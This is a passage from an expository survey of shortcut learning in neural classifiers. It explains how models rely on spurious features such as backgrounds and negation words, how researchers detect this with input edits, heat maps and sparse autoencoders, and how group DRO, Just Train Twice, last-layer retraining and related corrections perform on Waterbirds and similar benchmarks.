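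An average can also hide a shortcut that the test data do expose. If the colour rule is right on 90% of 900 test pictures and 10% of another 100, it scores 82% overall and still beats shape. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups like those 100, on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. They found such groups, some making up more than half of the test set. Such a search is bound to turn up some unfavourable examples, so it matters that the examples they found also shared a recognisable meaning.

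Designers can still change a model's inductive bias without knowing which correlation will break. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested classifiers that learn what the inputs of each class look like, then choose the class under which a new input is most probable. Such a model has to account for the whole input, not just the easiest cue that separates the classes. The study chose all its settings by in-distribution accuracy. At the same in-distribution accuracy, the generative classifiers did better than ordinary ones on the out-of-distribution measure for CelebA and a set of online comments, and possibly for a set of medical images. The other two benchmarks, including Waterbirds, did not show the same advantage. For CelebA and the comments, the measure was worst-group accuracy, so checking whether the new bias had helped still required group labels.

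## Finding and correcting reliance on a shortcut

A network does not necessarily use every correlation in its training data. *UNMASK* gives an example from MNLI, where the word "never" raises the odds of a contradiction by a factor of 2.86. A BERT model trained on MNLI's sentence pairs might rely on the word or ignore it. Researchers can find out which by editing the input, tracing a prediction back to parts of the input, or searching the network's internal features.

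### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct test removes the suspected feature, leaves everything else as it was and compares the two predictions. Let x be an input with the feature and x′ the same input without it. If p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to the label y that usually goes with the feature, the effect of the edit is

Δp = average of [p(y | x′) − p(y | x)].

If Δp is clearly negative, the network's answers depended on something the edit removed. In images, experimenters can swap the background or distort the texture. Text is harder to edit because deleting a word can change the right answer as well as the feature.

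The UNMASK tool automates this test for text. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any input. The tool keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the right answer, and a second model checks the result. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the right answer.

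The tool selected ten patterns in MNLI. By this test, BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither network relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it raised the odds of its label tenfold.

In two sets of film reviews, the tool again found words that predicted the label, but removing them had no significant effect on BERT in any of the 13 cases the tool could test. A sentiment classifier should detect words of praise. An edit that removes such words but keeps the review positive presumably replaces them with other praise, which BERT also detects.

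These rates cover only the patterns that the language model proposed, so they don't show how many shortcuts it missed. A shortcut based on topic or writing style could not be written as a short program. Edits also change more than their target. When several patterns occurred in the same example, the tool removed them together, so Δp is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

### Heat maps

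A designer with no particular feature in mind can start with a heat map, which marks the parts of an input that contributed to a prediction. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the network's output score and passes it backwards through the layers. A unit that supplied three quarters of the input to a later unit receives three quarters of that unit's relevance:

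R_j = (z_j / Σ_k z_k) × R,

where z_j is the contribution of unit j and R is the relevance to share out. At the end, every pixel has a share, and the shares add up to the original score.

Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise smiles in portraits with a watermark in one corner, which was usually bolder when the person was smiling. The heat maps highlighted the watermark. This shortcut was easy to see because the watermark and the face were in separate parts of the image. If a network relies on a colour cast that covers a whole microscope image, its heat map may highlight the same pixels as that of a network that relies on the tissue itself.

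Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations of a network's predictions reveal a shortcut to someone who does not know what to look for. They planted artefacts in training images and confirmed that the networks relied on them. They tried heat maps, measures of sensitivity to named concepts, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced a prediction. None was effective when the user did not know the artefact in advance, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes pointed to a shortcut in networks that did not use it.

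A heat map describes a single prediction. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups thousands of heat maps by similarity, in the hope that each group will correspond to a rule the network uses. Delzer and Bender tested it on sets of 1,000 pictures in which the rare groups had only ten pictures each. When the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background, SpRAy sorted the pictures almost perfectly. With the watermarked portraits, only six of the 30 pictures it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, it produced no usable groups.

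Delzer and Bender knew which shortcuts to look for and still needed long searches through the settings, so a designer who didn't know would probably do worse. SpRAy also grouped some portraits by background colour and some tissue images by a black bar across the picture. These features could be real shortcuts that nobody had planned, but the researchers had no labels to check this.

Another way to combine explanations is to put them into words. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, trained sound classifiers on clips in which the target sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. They silenced short segments of each clip to find which mattered most to the classifier, and kept the top tenth. Six audio-language models described what remained, and another language model extracted recurring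 concepts. A concept counted only if at least three of the six produced it.

Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse on clips without the second sound, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. The liquids classifier's score fell from 84.7% to 57.9% on clips without women's speech. The method identified the shortcut in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where birdsong came with wind, it produced only "continuous sound", which might have led a person to listen again. The fifth classifier, for dogs, showed no measurable reliance on the ticking clocks in its training clips, and the method correctly reported none. One such control is too few to estimate the rate of false alarms reliably. Some of the concepts the method produced were plainly wrong, such as "explosion" for applause.

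### Searching the network's internal features

Instead of examining the input, researchers can search the network's own units for one that responds to the shortcut. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, first separated the signals. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a longer list of numbers, most of them close to zero, and then reconstructs the original from the list. Its loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on the size of the numbers:

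loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |h_j|,

where x is the layer's activity, x̂ is the reconstruction and h_j are the numbers in the list.

The researchers then measured how strongly each h_j correlated with the presence of the shortcut in labelled pictures. They set the most strongly correlated 1% to zero and passed the reconstruction to the unchanged final layer. For a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 83.3% using only 25 labelled pictures per group. Worst-group accuracy still reached 81.8% when all the labelled pictures showed waterbirds. The older AlexNet reached only 41.2%, up from 20.2%.

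As with word overlap, the correlation alone doesn't show that the network relies on the background, only that it represents it. The change in accuracy after muting is better evidence that the network's answers depended on the background. The test is still imprecise, because accuracy stayed about level until the researchers had muted more than 70% of the units on the list, many of which cannot have been specific to the background. The search also needs labels for the shortcut, so researchers can use it only to test for a shortcut they already suspect.

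### The four groups in Waterbirds

Researchers have tested most corrections on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues used oceans and lakes for its water backgrounds and forests for its land backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The table also gives a network's accuracy after standard training, as reported in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

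| Group | Training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |

The network's average accuracy is 97.3% if the groups keep their training proportions, but 85.4% if all four count equally.

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set, which researchers use to choose settings, by placing half of each type of bird on land and half on water. This gives even the combinations that are rare in training enough pictures. They point out that a designer would normally have a validation set as skewed as the training set, which would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier.

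### Group-robust training

Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst. If group g has n_g training examples, the objective is

minimise over w: max over g of (1/n_g) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ), summing over the examples i in group g.

This is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high:

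1. Give all groups equal weight.
2. Pick a group at random and an example from it, and calculate the loss ℓ.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(aℓ), where a is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight, and return to step 2.

Suppose waterbirds on land have a loss of 2 and landbirds on land a loss of 0.1. With a step size of 0.01, after 100 draws from each group, the waterbirds' weight is e^1.9 (about 6.7) times the landbirds' weight.

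The group DRO objective alone did not reliably help. On the CelebA portraits, group DRO and standard training both scored 41.1% in the worst group. Large networks can fit every training example, including the rare ones, and once all the losses are close to zero, group DRO has little left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large weights, so that the network could no longer fit every example. On Waterbirds, standard training with this penalty reached only 35.7% accuracy on the rare group's training pictures and 21.3% on new ones. Group DRO with the same penalty scored 97.5% and 84.6%.

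Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Group DRO assumes that a network can learn the core feature from the available examples once its loss depends on them and it cannot memorise them. It also requires a group label for every training example, though approximate groups can be enough. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the exact groups and 37.8% with standard training.

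### Just Train Twice

Labelling every training example is expensive, so Liu and colleagues used a network's mistakes to guess which examples belong to the rare groups. Their method, Just Train Twice, has two stages. The first trains a network in the standard way but stops early, then collects the training examples it gets wrong in an error set E. The second trains a new network on the loss

λ Σ(i in E) ℓᵢ + Σ(i not in E) ℓᵢ,

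where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and λ is greater than 1, so the earlier mistakes count more.

The method assumes that a network learns the shortcut before the core feature, as often happens with gradient descent, so its early mistakes are mostly exceptions to the shortcut. On Waterbirds, this was only partly true. The error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but they made up just 19% of it. A little over half of the set were waterbirds on water, which fit the correlation. The first network probably missed them because only 23% of the training pictures show waterbirds. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's benefit comes from correcting the imbalance between the two labels.

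The method needs group labels for tuning but not for training. The first stage has to stop at the right time, which on Waterbirds was after 40 to 60 passes through the data. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5%, below the 72.6% of a standard network tuned for worst-group accuracy. A small number of labels was enough for tuning, as the method scored 86.9% with 119 labelled validation pictures, though it scored 76.0% with half as many.

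The method can also fail when a model makes few errors on the training data. *UNMASK* left the method out of a test on online comments because BERT got only about 3% of the training examples wrong.

### Retraining the last layer

The other two corrections change how the whole network learns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) that this is often unnecessary, because standard training already teaches the network the core feature and the last layer just gives it too little weight.

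When ordinary Waterbirds networks were tested on birds against a plain grey background, worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, from 73.8% on the usual pictures. For a network trained without any exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%, so the background had hardly interfered with learning about birds.

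These networks had started from ImageNet weights, which may already have contained good bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object below. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks misclassified every picture where it didn't. A new last layer could still recover the lower object if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When 1% or 5% of the training pictures had a digit that didn't match the label, a new last layer could recover the vehicles too. Shah and colleagues had shown that networks can answer without using complex features, but those features may still be present inside the network.

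The correction, called deep feature reweighting, takes three steps:

1. Train the network on all the data in the standard way.
2. Collect a small set with equally many examples from every group, preferably ones the network has not trained on.
3. Discard the last layer and train a new one on the balanced set, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the validation data. They repeated the last step with ten random selections and averaged the resulting weights.

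The table compares the three corrections on Waterbirds. Each row gives a method's own baseline, because the standard networks differed in their settings.

| Correction | Examples with group labels | Worst group: standard → corrected | Average: standard → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 63.7% → 91.4% | 97.0% → 93.5% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 72.6% → 86.7% | 97.3% → 93.3% |
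| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |

The baselines differ by 11 points, so a gap of a point or two between the corrections means little. Gains were smaller on MNLI, where the shortcut is a negation word. Standard training scored 65.9% to 67.9%, and the corrections scored 72.6% to 77.7%.

Last-layer retraining fails if the core feature does not reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and that retraining on features from all layers significantly improves worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. The results in *UNMASK* vary by task. With groups defined by the tool's own patterns, retraining BERT's last layer raised worst-group accuracy on online comments from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1%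 that Kirichenko and colleagues had achieved with human labels. It brought no improvement in language inference.

### Corrections with very few exceptions

Delzer and Bender tested corrections under harsher conditions than Waterbirds, with eight training and two validation images in each rare group. They used two versions of each of four image datasets, plus a medical dataset in its original form, which had somewhat more exceptions.

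One study compared group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods based on explanations. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that separates pictures with the shortcut from those without it, and removes that direction. RR-ClArC uses the same direction but retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to it. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, a generator alters each picture just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher judges whether the correct answer has also changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label.

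The table gives the mean of their results on the nine data sets, using true group labels for every method that needs them.

| Method | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% |

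Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally do better, and that counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped to develop, is the most consistent. That method also used more outside information than the others, because its teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the data instead of a human expert. A designer with eight exceptions does not have balanced data. A human expert might fill the role, but would need to know enough to judge thousands of altered pictures.

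The conditions also put the two older methods at a disadvantage. To keep the comparison even, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on pictures the network had already seen, usually only 32. The network already classified most of these correctly, so there was almost no loss to learn from. But on the medical set, with 93 pictures per group, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method. Group DRO started from a network that had already fitted the data, although it is normally used from the start of training.

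Choosing settings was a problem for almost every method. With two validation pictures in a group, a network that guesses has a one in four chance of getting both right, so a search through many settings will find some that do well by luck. Labels from SpRAy made this worse. In one version of the smile task, RR-ClArC scored 68.7% on average across the groups with true labels and 57.0% with SpRAy's labels. The search had produced a much better network, but it wasn't chosen because some validation pictures were mislabelled.

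No ranking of these methods is likely to hold for every problem. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another. They advise designers to rely on the benchmark most similar to their own problem, but designers can choose that benchmark only if they have a fair idea of what the shortcut is.

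### What a correction can cost

On Waterbirds, all three corrections lowered average accuracy by 3.5 to 4 points when the test kept the training proportions. Standard training is the better choice if conditions will not change. If all four groups became equally common, Liu and colleagues' standard network would score 85.4%, while Just Train Twice would score at least 86.7%, because that is its accuracy on its worst group.

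A correction can also increase reliance on a shortcut that nobody has labelled. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a dataset of car pictures with two shortcuts: the background and an object beside the car. Methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on the other. Balancing the backgrounds leaves the link between the object and the label intact, so once the background no longer helps lower the loss, the network may rely on the object as the next easiest feature.

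Removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when no other shortcut is present, as Khani and Liang (2021) proved for linear models in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. Suppose the right answer is y = 2a + 2b, and a linear model also sees a feature s = a + b, which has no effect of its own on the answer. The only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. With s, the model learns to predict a + s, which equals 2a + b. Without s, it predicts 2a, which doubles its error whenever b is not zero.

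| Model | Learned rule | Prediction for a = 1, b = 1 (right answer 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Without s | 2a | 2 |
| With s = a + b | a + s | 3 |
| With s = a − b | a + s | 1 |

The training example contains no information about feature b, but a model that uses the spurious feature s gets some indirectly. This helps if s changes with b in the same direction as the answer does and hurts if it changes in the opposite direction. Whether to remove s therefore depends on a relationship that the training data do not show. Khani and Liang found that removal can lower accuracy even when the data are balanced, and that it can make a model more vulnerable to other spurious features. Their experiments on toxic comments and CelebA showed similar effects in nonlinear models.

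### Using an unstable feature safely

An unreliable feature may still be useful if a model can learn how it relates to the label in the current environment. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, proposed a method that first learns a stable predictor from several training environments. In a new environment, it uses the stable predictor's predictions as provisional labels to relearn how the unstable features relate to the label.

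The coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues show why this can work. In the test environment, shape is right 75% of the time and colour 10% of the time. The two cues agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.30.

Measuring this 30% requires no true labels. If training shows that shape is right 75% of the time, solving the equation gives colour's accuracy as 10%. The model should therefore reverse its colour predictions, which gives 90% accuracy, whereas a model that discarded colour could not exceed 75%.

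The calculation assumes that the two cues make their errors independently for each label, as does Eastwood and colleagues' proof. If the supposedly stable predictor partly used colour, the agreement would be misleading. The method also needs a batch of unlabelled examples from the new environment, and enough variety among the training environments to identify the stable feature. There is often no guarantee that the data have this variety.

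Someone has to supply that variety, as well as the groups, the balanced set or the teacher that the other methods need. *UNMASK* assigns part of this work to a language model, but the instruction to look for patterns that are not logically necessary for the task still draws on knowledge from outside the training set. In effect, each correction gives the network a new inductive bias, chosen by someone who already knows which feature to distrust or how to recognise an unstable one. The same procedures would work equally well if that person chose to distrust the other feature instead. Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results when they reversed the Waterbirds task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the distraction.
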